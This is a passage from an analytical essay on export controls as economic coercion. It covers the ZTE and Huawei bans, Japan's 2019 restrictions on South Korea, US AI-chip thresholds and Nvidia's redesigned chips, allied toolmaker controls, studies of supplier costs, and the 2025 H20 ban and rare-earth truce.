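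On 13 May, four weeks after the order, President Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back in business, fast", because the ban had cost too many jobs in China, as Fortune (2018) reported. The next day he added that ZTE bought a large share of its parts from American companies, according to Communications Today. Trump had begun to retreat, but the ban stayed in force for another two months.

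The settlement, which BIS approved on 8 June, was still expensive. ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow, and BIS lifted the ban on 13 July. ZTE was also put on probation for ten years, during which BIS could impose a suspended ten-year ban (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018*, 2018). The company had to replace the boards of two companies, dismiss every employee above the rank of senior vice president and accept compliance officers chosen by Washington (Detrick, *Senate Moves to Block Trump’s Settlement With China’s ZTE*, 2018). The ban probably succeeded in making ZTE obey export law. ZTE had defied a suspended $300 million fine, but less than eight weeks under the ban persuaded it to accept terms that it would hardly have considered a year before.

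The White House mixed ZTE's punishment with diplomacy. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, called the deal a "personal favor" to Xi, meant to create goodwill before a summit with North Korea. China had demanded relief for ZTE in trade talks, but the talks broke down anyway, and the United States imposed tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods. The Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would restore the ban (The Week, *Senate rebukes Trump, votes to reinstate penalties against ZTE*), but Congress dropped the provision in July. Senator Marco Rubio said it was given up in exchange for a deal to tighten the screening of foreign investment (Los Angeles Times, *Congress to leave Trump’s deal with China’s ZTE untouched*, 2018). Beijing could reasonably conclude that an American president might lift a ban for reasons unrelated to the conduct that led to it.

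ZTE recovered quickly. Its revenue fell 21.4 per cent in 2018, but it was profitable again by the third quarter, according to *Despite a $1 billion loss ZTE is seeing light*. ZTE (2019) attributed its 2018 loss of 6.98 billion yuan mainly to the penalty and losses from the ban. The Chinese government's reaction probably mattered more in the long run. Within days of the order, Laser Focus World's *ZTE ban could trigger optical communications consolidation* (2018) reported that the state-run Global Times had called the ban a strong push for China to strengthen its domestic chip industry.

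### Huawei, 2019 to 2021

Huawei was a much harder target than ZTE. It designed many of its own chips, and its 2018 revenue of 721.2 billion yuan, reported in Xinhua's *Huawei Reports Robust 2018 Revenue, Profit Growth* (2019), was more than eight times ZTE's. On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a licence to supply Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 destinations with any item subject to American export rules, with a presumption of denial. The bureau cited an indictment that accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation.

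Huawei had no suspended penalty that it could avoid by complying, and no stated way to earn relief. A week later, Trump said that a trade deal might include Huawei, so its chance of relief depended on negotiations in which it had no part. In June, after meeting Xi in Osaka, he said that American firms could go on selling to it. The trade agreement that the United States and China signed in January 2020 left Huawei out.

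American firms sold Huawei about $11 billion of goods in 2018, and its equipment was in use in many countries, including in rural networks in the United States. Four days after the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) created a temporary general licence that allowed certain transactions to continue, mainly to keep existing networks running and existing phones updated. BIS extended the licence several times (Visual Compliance) before letting it expire in August 2020. Meanwhile, it tightened the listing by adding 46 more affiliates in August 2019 to stop Huawei from buying through them.

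A gap in the law weakened the restriction further. Goods made outside the United States generally fell under the listing only if American content made up more than 25 per cent of their value. Micron, the American memory maker, resumed some shipments within weeks on this basis, and TSMC went on making the chips that Huawei designed. Huawei also stockpiled, raising its inventories by nearly three-quarters in 2019. Its revenue grew in both 2019 and 2020, reaching 891.4 billion yuan in 2020.

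BIS closed most of the gap in two steps. In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools or software. TSMC had earned roughly 14 per cent of its 2019 revenue from Huawei, but it stopped taking Huawei's orders at once and made its last deliveries in September. In August BIS extended the rule to chips that other firms designed, to stop Huawei from buying from a company such as Taiwan's MediaTek. TSMC's revenue still rose by about a quarter in 2020, because other customers wanted the capacity. In the model, C was high for the managers when they gave up their second-largest customer, but it was close to zero for the company a few months later.

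Huawei's revenue fell 28.6 per cent in 2021, to 636.8 billion yuan, according to Fierce Network. Revenue from phones and other consumer goods halved, while sales to telecoms operators fell 7 per cent and sales to businesses rose 2 per cent, TechNode (2022) reported. Phones were hit hardest because they sell on processor speed and Huawei could no longer get the newest processors, whereas it had stocks of the older chips that base stations can use for years. In late 2020 the US government also licensed Qualcomm to sell chips for 4G phones to Huawei, which let the company keep a reduced phone business but left it out of the newer 5G market.

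The fall in revenue slightly overstates the direct effect of the ban, because Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020. However, Huawei sold Honor mainly so that the brand could buy chips again, so the ban indirectly caused much of that loss too. Net profit rose 76 per cent, but Li (2022), in *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop*, attributed the rise to asset sales and better efficiency, so it is a poor measure of how the business was doing.

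Huawei spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2021, 41 per cent more than in 2018, even though its revenue was 12 per cent lower. It reported that its HarmonyOS operating system was running on more than 220 million of its devices, and that more than 20 Chinese cities were planning or building AI computing centres for its Ascend chips. Huawei had developed HarmonyOS before the ban, but losing Google's services on its new phones gave it a reason to promote the system. It still needed a manufacturer for the Ascend chips, and their later history depends on how far Chinese factories could replace TSMC.

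Lind and Mastanduno argue that Huawei adapted to the 2020 rules and came back, arguably stronger, by developing its own technology and moving into new products. Some press coverage at the time had called the rules a "lethal blow" to the company. Their account describes Huawei fairly, but it leaves open whether American policy failed. The rules knocked Huawei out of the top rank of smartphone makers for several years, and TSMC's most advanced production lines remained closed to it. The policy failed if it was meant to destroy Huawei, but largely worked if it was meant to keep Huawei's chips behind the best. It also gave a capable company a strong reason to catch up.

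### Japan and South Korea, 2019

On 1 July 2019, while the first Huawei licence was running, Japan announced that firms would need a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. The materials were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, used in flexible displays. Japanese firms made an estimated 70 per cent of the world's high-purity hydrogen fluoride and around 90 per cent of the other two. Japan's government cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls, but South Koreans widely saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of forced labour during colonial rule.

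Hydrogen fluoride looked like a well-chosen chokepoint because Japan seemed able to threaten a much larger South Korean industry while losing few sales. In 2018, South Korea imported only about $67 million of the chemical from Japan and exported about $127 billion of semiconductors, nearly 2,000 times as much.

Tokyo never imposed a full ban. It approved a first shipment of photoresist in August and some liquid hydrogen fluoride in November, and South Korea's chip factories kept running. The restriction therefore did little immediate harm but made the danger of depending on Japan obvious. Seoul promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6.5 billion) over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment, while South Korean firms such as Soulbrain expanded production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride. The restriction also gave chipmakers a reason to spend months testing a new supplier's chemicals.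 They had little reason to do so before, because a bad batch can ruin many wafers.

This hurt Japanese suppliers. Operating profit at Stella Chemifa, a leading producer of hydrogen fluoride, fell by nearly 90 per cent in the first quarter after the announcement. South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan were about $9 million in 2020, and Japan's share of those imports fell from 42 per cent in 2018 to about 8 per cent in 2022. A consumer boycott also hurt Japanese exporters of beer and cars, and it belongs in R even though it had nothing to do with semiconductors.

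Photoresist was harder to replace. Japan still supplied about 77 per cent of South Korea's imports in 2022, down from 93 per cent. Some of the new supply came from a joint venture in Belgium where JSR, a Japanese company, made advanced photoresists, so a Japanese firm still earned money from part of the diversification. South Korea had the most success replacing the material that a competent chemical company could learn to make, and the least with photoresist, which took decades of specialised knowledge.

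Park's model of the dispute predicts that a new supplier will stay after a ban ends, so he concludes that a government can lose its leverage by using it. He adds that officials will struggle to foresee this because potential suppliers keep their investment plans private. Hydrogen fluoride fits his account closely, since South Korean buyers did not return when Japan began approving shipments. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the forced labour victims through a South Korean foundation. This could count as a late success for Tokyo, but the president also wanted closer security ties with Japan, and nearly four years is a long time for export restrictions to work.

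The dispute mainly shows the risk of half-measures. Japan's restrictions frightened its customers but let them keep working while they looked for other suppliers. A government could make the same mistake with an AI chip ban, although Chinese buyers would find modern Nvidia processors much harder to replace than acid.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

The United States began restricting AI chips before it published a rule. On 26 August 2022 officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 processor and forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement might affect about $400 million of Chinese sales in the current quarter, nearly 7 per cent of its forecast revenue of $5.9 billion, although it hoped that some customers would accept other products. It also warned that the requirement could delay the H100, which was partly developed in China. Within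 a week of the notice, the government made an exception to protect its own supplier by allowing Nvidia to continue that development work.

BIS published the full rule on 7 October. Its declared aims were to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and its ability to build supercomputers and make its own advanced chips. BIS argued that China used these capabilities to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and support surveillance of its citizens.

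A chip needed a licence if its processing performance, measured much like the TPP of the 2023 rule, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory. The second condition mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of processors at once, and these must constantly share results.

Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes a second. It narrowly met both conditions, which suggests that BIS set the thresholds with this chip in mind. The H100, with about 989 trillion operations a second, scores roughly 15,800 and has links of 900 gigabytes a second. AMD said that the restrictions also affected its MI250. A chip as fast as the A100 but with slower links remained legal to sell,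 and Nvidia soon designed one.

Other parts of the rule covered ways China might get round a ban on finished chips. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips made abroad, and TSMC reportedly suspended production for Biren, a Shanghai company that had designed a rival to Nvidia's processors. Exporters also needed a licence for any item they knew would go into a large Chinese supercomputer, defined as one with 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power (100 million billion operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet.

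The rule required suppliers to get a licence before equipping any Chinese plant that made logic chips with the three-dimensional transistors typical of 16 or 14 nanometre production and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory of 128 layers or more. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to help such a plant, even if they used no American goods. This was a new and blunt use of the government's power over its own people. American engineers stopped servicing machines at Chinese plants, and ASML told its American staff to do the same. At first, the toolmakers stood to lose more than Nvidia. Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, which owned factories in China, received one-year exemptions.

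### Why Washington presented the controls as denial

Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal had no point at which Washington would be satisfied, so Washington had no concession to ask of Beijing.

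This removed the problem that had undermined the earlier cases. Washington did not need China to believe a threat, because the restriction took effect almost as soon as BIS announced it. Nor could China escape the controls by offering something in a trade negotiation, as it had for ZTE. Officials also had reason not to bargain because Washington wanted the cooperation of Japanese and Dutch toolmakers. If officials called the chips a military danger and then allowed their sale in return for soybean purchases, Japan and the Netherlands would have reason to doubt the danger. American offers to relax CoCom's controls had raised the same doubt among Cold War allies.

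The first inequality also looked favourable. D was large by the government's own account, and the $400 million that Nvidia might lose in a quarter was small. China retaliated little at first. It filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and Washington maintained that trade judges should not rule on national security. So threats to add controls became more believable and promises to remove existing ones less so, which gave Chinese firms good reason to plan as if the controls would last.

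Chinese firms could also rely for a while on chips they already had. In November 2022, executives at Baidu, a search engine and AI company, told investors that it had enough advanced chips for the near term.

But the framing could not bind a later government. No statute required BIS to keep the thresholds, and a president who cared less about the lead and more about exports could lower D even if China did nothing.

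### What people predicted

Supporters of the rule often made bolder claims than the officials who wrote it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the United States was strangling parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". Lind and Mastanduno collected similar claims from the press that the controls had "hobbled" Chinese chipmaking. The historian Chris Miller later made the more modest claim that even the best export controls could only throw sand in the gears.

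Miller's account has held up best. Lind and Mastanduno cite observers who found that Chinese chipmakers ran short of equipment and produced limited numbers of usable chips. Chinese firms nonetheless kept producing AI chips, and Huawei survived.

Critics predicted that controls would expand, leak and cause disputes with allies. The list of restricted goods did grow, which Lind and Mastanduno consider normal for such regimes. Other critics warned that the controls would hurt American firms. A 2020 Boston Consulting Group study, commissioned by the American semiconductor industry's trade association, estimated that American chip companies would lose 8 percentage points of world market share within three to five years if the restrictions then in force continued, and 18 points if the United States broke completely with China. American companies' share has stayed at about half of the market, and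 Nvidia has grown enormously even though it now leaves Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecasts.

The AI boom accounts for much of this growth, and American firms might have grown even faster with Chinese customers. The growth still shows that the critics overestimated C, at least for Nvidia, because they did not foresee how many other buyers there would be. Their prediction about substitutes is harder to judge because China had been funding a domestic chip industry since well before 2018. Some of what it built after 2022 would have existed anyway, and nobody can observe how much.

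Supporters also assumed that Washington would keep the controls in place long enough for the gap to widen. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips at 23.6 times under the earlier rules and 3.54 times after a recent change in American policy. The gap narrowed because Washington relaxed its rules, not because Chinese engineers matched Nvidia's chips.

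## 2023 and 2024: redesigned chips, allied toolmakers and the cost to suppliers

In November 2022, about a month after the October rule, Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The slower links took it outside the rule. In March 2023 Nvidia cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result as the H800. It also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon in these chips as basically identical to that in the restricted ones.

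With slower links, processors that train a model together spend more time waiting for each other's results. Skilled programmers can avoid much of the delay by sending less data or by scheduling other calculations while the data travels. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s. BIS concluded that the redesigned chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2025).

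So Nvidia obeyed the rule and defeated much of its purpose. A chip designer can see from any published threshold exactly what to change, then switch off whichever measured feature customers will miss least. This costs little because the chip already exists. Regulators take longer to respond, and BIS took a year.

Chinese buyers seem to have expected the gap to close. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, roughly $1 billion for A800s due that year and the rest for delivery in 2024. The new rule came before most of the order could ship.

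### The October 2023 thresholds and the H20

On 17 October 2023 BIS announced a rule that dropped the link-speed test. The TPP limit of 4,800 now applied regardless of a chip's link speed, so it covered both the A800 and the H800. A week later Washington told Nvidia that the restrictions on its chips applied immediately, without the planned 30-day delay. BIS also extended the presumption of denial to buyers with a parent company in China, even if the chips were going to another country.

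A data-centre chip fell into the rule's lower tier if it met either of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, with a performance density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92;
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a performance density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both conditions. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1 per cent below the first condition's limit of 2,400. Because its TPP is above 1,600, it also needed a density below 3.2 to avoid the second. The H20 uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon with most of the computing power switched off, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. The density test was meant to catch small, efficient chips, but it also gave Nvidia a reason to use silicon inefficiently, since the H20 would have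 needed a licence if it had reached the same speed with less than 740 square millimetres.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
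| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Within weeks of the rule, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published details of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, and observed that Nvidia had placed them right at the limits. The L20 has a density of about 3.1, and would have been restricted at 3.2. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just under the limit of 1,600.

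The H20 was much weaker than the H800 for training, and matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 takes nearly seven of them. But the speed of running a finished model often depends on memory, because the processor has to read much of the model from memory for each piece of text it produces. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and reads it about a fifth faster. SemiAnalysis judged that an H20 would run finished models faster than an H100. Nvidia had also restored the 900-gigabyte links, since BIS no longer limited their speed.

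Whether the H20 defeated the rule's aim depends on what the aim was. If BIS meant to hold back the training of large models, the H20 fitted the policy fairly well. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the 23.6-fold gap between the H20 and Nvidia's best chip of 2025. The gap would be only 3.54-fold if China could still buy the H800. But if BIS also wanted to limit how widely China could use AI, its threshold left out the most relevant measurement.

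The government's statements about redesigned chips were mixed. On 2 December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nine days later she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, provided they were not the most advanced. Nvidia sold the H20 throughout 2024, and Washington banned it only in April 2025, under another president. Nvidia had good reason to discount the warning. Chinese buyers could doubt American resolve too, but they also had reason to buy early, since a legal chip might not stay legal.

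### Why the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan

Restricting chipmaking machines was a different problem for Washington, because American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips but share the equipment market with Dutch and Japanese firms. A ban on Lam Research's etching machines would achieve little if Tokyo Electron sold its own instead, as the Cold War trade in milling machines had shown.

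Lithography is an even clearer case, because no American company makes the relevant machines. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. ASML could still sell China the previous generation, called deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which Nikon of Japan also makes. Factories can expose the same layer several times with these machines to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows, though this takes longer and causes more defects. SMIC made 7-nanometre chips this way.

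The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but never published it. Japan then required licences for 23 types of equipment from 23 July, and the Netherlands required them for ASML's more advanced DUV immersion machines from 1 September. Neither named China as the target. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025), an economic security specialist at the Center for a New American Security, regards the agreement as a political success because the governments agreed on joint controls in peacetime and outside the usual international bodies. She credits long technical consultations and the goodwill that the Biden administration had built, partly by working with the same allies on sanctions against Russia.

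The allied controls were still narrower than the American ones. Kilcrease notes that, unlike the United States, Japan and the Netherlands never barred their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron also kept servicing machines in China. Chipmaking machines need constant adjustment and spare parts, so a factory that loses its supplier's engineers will gradually produce less. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, refused an exporter's request to let firms send replacement parts for equipment they had sold legally before October 2022, because withholding the parts would make the controls more effective.

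The controls also came with plenty of warning. More than seven months passed between the agreement and the first Dutch licence requirement, and ASML could deliver some machines until the end of 2023. Chinese customs figures show about $1.1 billion of lithography imports from the Netherlands that December, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier. BIS had introduced its 2022 rule abruptly to prevent this kind of stockpiling. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were also stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, and BIS did not restrict sales of the most useful kinds until that December.

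ASML made 29 per cent of its 2023 sales to customers in China, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025). In the second quarter of 2024, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's $5.2 billion of machine sales, compared with 15 to 20 per cent historically, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe. CEPA also reports that China accounted for over 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's almost $12 billion of sales in the year to March 2024.

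American toolmakers complained, with partial justification, that their rivals were filling the gap, but their own Chinese sales were also rising. Lam earned 26 per cent of its revenue in China in the year to June 2023 and 42 per cent the year after, because Chinese factories were buying every kind of older equipment that remained legal. Some of these purchases were for ordinary expansion in cheaper chips, and the sales figures don't separate them from stockpiling.

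In July 2024 American officials told allies that unless they restricted older machines and servicing, the United States might act alone and use the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron. ASML's shares fell 11 per cent, cutting its market value by $46.7 billion, and Tokyo Electron's fell 7.5 per cent. Among American companies, Applied Materials fell 7.8 per cent and Nvidia 6.6 per cent, although remarks by Donald Trump about Taiwan's defence also unsettled chip investors that day. Unnamed Japanese officials said that Tokyo would not comply. CEPA said the Netherlands might seek European countermeasures.

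Within two weeks the administration was suggesting that it would exempt the allies. BIS's December 2024 rule extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made tools, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, though not South Korea or Taiwan. This resembles Reagan's retreat over the Siberian pipeline, except that Washington gave way before imposing anything. It needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to enforce the controls they already had, so a punitive rule could have done it more harm than good.

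The threat may still have had some effect. In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require its own licences for two older DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i. BIS had already claimed authority in October 2023 over sales of these machines to advanced Chinese factories, so the Dutch may have acted mainly to regain control of those decisions. The dispute about older machines and servicing continued, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, aims to force the allies to act.

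### What the restrictions cost suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the US Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts, provides the most careful estimate of the cost to American firms. They matched the Chinese organisations that BIS had placed on its restricted lists with a database of which companies supply which. The resulting sample has 156 American suppliers with a listed customer and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022.

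They then measured how far each supplier's share price departed from what general market movements would predict, from ten days before a listing to twenty days after. The shares fell 2.5 per cent on average, or $857 million per company, which comes to roughly $130 billion across 156 companies. Most of the fall came within a few days of the listing.

To measure the effects on business, they compared suppliers with similar-sized exporters in the same industry whose Chinese customers BIS had not listed. Over the three years after a listing, the affected firms' revenue fell 8.6 per cent and their workforce 6.6 per cent relative to the comparison group. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks lent them less and charged more. But capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that firms kept their long-term plans and cut staff instead.

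The suppliers didn't find customers at home, in Europe or in allied parts of Asia to replace those they had lost. They also pulled back from Chinese firms that BIS had not listed, ending 50 to 75 per cent more of these relationships and starting 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. Some probably feared that an unlisted buyer would pass goods to a listed one, or that BIS would list it next. The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China, and the non-American firms that already sold to them earned more, especially those from countries allied with the United States. The agreement with Japan and the Netherlands was supposed to prevent such gains by allied firms.

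The study is weaker evidence about AI chips than people have claimed. CEPA wrote that American controls had wiped out $130 billion of chip companies' value since 2022, apparently a garbled version of the Federal Reserve figure. The study's share-price sample ends in 2022 and includes suppliers in several industries, with customers in telecoms, transport and electronics. The study also counts customer relationships rather than sales to each customer, so a chipmaker that lost a Chinese buyer but sold twice as much to Microsoft would appear not to have replaced the lost buyer. The fall in revenue shows that the average firm didn't make up its losses by selling more to existing customers, but a firm in a booming market could.

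The share-price losses may not have lasted either. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025) finds that mutual funds holding these shares sold shares in affected suppliers and in other exporters to China, and that the suppliers' prices later recovered. The paper offers two explanations. Heavy selling may have pushed prices down temporarily, in which case $130 billion overstates the damage. Or investors may have begun to demand higher returns for holding shares exposed to political risk, in which case part of the recovery is compensation for that risk.

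CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, studied the 30 companies that were in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a list of leading chip firms, in September 2024. He sorted them by whether their managers had told investors that the controls affected them, and compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, both groups increased their spending by about 30 per cent. After the October 2022 rule, the affected companies increased theirs by 68 per cent and the others by 27 per cent. He also read the companies' earnings calls and found no manager who reported that the controls had reduced innovation.

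The study does not show that export controls stimulate research. The 2022 rule applied to the most advanced AI chips, so the companies it affected were largely the ones that profited from the AI boom, as Schumacher acknowledges. Choosing firms from an index taken at the end of the period also favours those that had done well. The study tested whether research spending fell, but did not address the harder question of whether it would have risen even more with Chinese customers.

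The two studies are compatible. The Federal Reserve study found lost revenue but no significant fall in capital spending, and CSIS didn't examine revenue closely. Together they suggest that controls can hurt a typical supplier without reducing investment by the strongest ones.

### Does lost revenue weaken research?

The chip industry has long argued that it needs foreign sales to fund research. According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body for American chipmakers with billions of dollars at stake, said that worldwide sales pay for research, which then wins more sales. It said American firms would lose the scale to finance this without China.

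ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if American chip firms lost all their Chinese sales, which it estimates at $77 billion in 2024. ITIF is a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. American chip firms spend 17.7 per cent of revenue on research. At that rate, the lost sales would have funded about $14 billion of research, a quarter of the industry's research budget. The paper also projects that the industry would lose over 80,000 jobs and that, after five years, the American share of the world chip market would be about 38 per cent instead of 48.

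ITIF describes this case as hypothetical, and it is far more drastic than any American policy so far. In ITIF's mildest scenario, the Entity List costs American firms a tenth of their Chinese revenue, and the research loss is only about $1.4 billion. ITIF also divides the $77 billion in lost sales among other countries by existing market share, which gives South Korean firms $21 billion, mostly for memory, and Chinese firms only $9 billion. If these proportions are about right, allies would benefit first from an American withdrawal, although ITIF expects China's own industry to gain over the longer run.

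The argument's weakest step is the assumption that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. Nvidia's annual reports, which cover years ending in late January, show that the two can be only loosely connected.

| Financial year | Revenue | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Research and development | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | $7.3 billion | 27% |
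| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | $8.7 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | $12.9 billion | 10% |

If Nvidia had lost all its Chinese revenue in the 2025 financial year and cut research spending in proportion, the cut would have been about $1.7 billion. Its research budget actually grew by $4.2 billion that year. In the 2026 financial year, Nvidia spent more than $18 billion on research and had revenue of about $216 billion.

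The table also shows that Nvidia's Chinese revenue tripled during two years of controls, largely because of the redesigned chips. Its dependence on China fell because sales elsewhere grew faster. In November 2023, after the October rule, Nvidia said that China and the other newly restricted destinations had been supplying 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. In the next quarter China's share was in the middle single digits, yet Nvidia's total revenue rose from $18.1 billion to $22.1 billion. Demand for its chips exceeded what its manufacturers could produce, so Nvidia had other buyers for nearly every processor it could not sell to China.

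That reply to the industry's argument holds only while the shortage lasts, and it doesn't apply equally to every firm. Toolmakers had warned of a "death spiral" of falling sales and research, but ICLE reports that the first two years of controls were very good for their business. Much of that business came from Chinese purchases of older machines. A stricter rule would end those purchases, and stockpiling may have moved some of them forward from later years. A small supplier with one large Chinese customer can't count on finding other buyers.

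Easing American controls would not necessarily win back the lost sales either. China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products in 2023, and ITIF notes that Micron intends to stop supplying server chips to China. CSIS researchers also dispute the idea that Chinese firms develop substitutes mainly in response to American restrictions. In Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024), they suggest that if the United States sold China nuclear submarines, American shipyards would make a lot of money for a while and China would copy the submarines as fast as it could. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives the example of Tesla, whose Chinese factory helped train the suppliers and staff of its present competitors. Chinese customers were less committed to domestic chips than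 Beijing was, however, and many had little reason to settle for Huawei's while they could buy Nvidia's.

The redesigned chips exposed Nvidia to a new risk. It could sell H100s barred from China to almost anyone else, but few buyers outside China wanted the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, so a change in the rules could make its H20 stock worthless. When Washington did ban H20 sales to China, Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion hit, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*.

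## 2025: the H20 ban, China's mineral controls and the truce

By early 2025 the H20 was the best Nvidia processor that Chinese companies could legally buy, and they bought $4.6 billion worth in about ten weeks. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the chip to China. Officials said the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) disclosed the requirement in a filing six days later and said it would last for "the indefinite future".

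The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips or a combination of the two. This fixed a weakness in the 2023 thresholds, which ignored memory. AMD's MI308 also needed a licence, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. However, BIS imposed the requirement by letter to the companies, so officials could later undo it, too, without publishing a rule.

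Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and orders it could not cancel, less than the $5.5 billion it had first warned of. Nvidia (2025) also reported that it had failed to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next, a total of about $10.5 billion in under four months. Its revenue still rose 12 per cent on the previous quarter, to $44.1 billion, so Nvidia could bear the loss, although it had strong reason to fight the ban.

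The evidence of Washington's resolve was contradictory that week. On the day officials notified Nvidia of the H20 restriction, the American broadcaster NPR reported that the White House had dropped the plan after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at President Trump's Florida club.

### China's April controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium to a magnet keeps it strong when it gets hot, so most electric cars and many missiles and robots need these metals. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) lists the seven as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium.

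China imposed these controls in response to tariffs, five days before the H20 notice, so the chip ban did not provoke them. Washington did not present the ban as a reply to the controls either. The two restrictions became linked only when negotiators began to trade one for the other.

A licence requirement can work like a ban if officials process applications slowly. In May, China exported about three-quarters fewer rare-earth magnets than a year before. Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran short of magnets, and Suzuki paused production of its Swift in Japan. The minerals controls disrupted car factories within two months, much sooner than the loss of new H20s would disrupt a Chinese data centre.

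### Chip-design software for magnets

In Geneva on 12 May the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove the other measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. Each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. Washington said Beijing was issuing rare-earth licences too slowly. Beijing objected to BIS guidance, published the day after the agreement, warning companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules.

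In late May BIS told the three leading makers of electronic design automation (EDA) software that they needed licences to sell to China. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and the third is part of Germany's Siemens. Engineers cannot design an advanced chip without EDA software, which they use to lay out and test its billions of transistors. The three companies held more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market. Washington also restricted sales of jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics.

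This was coercion in the strict sense, because the United States had a demand that China could meet. After talks in London in June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that China was going to deliver rare earths and that once it did, "we'll take down our countermeasures". China's magnet exports more than doubled between May and June, and BIS withdrew the software requirement on 2 July, less than six weeks after imposing it.

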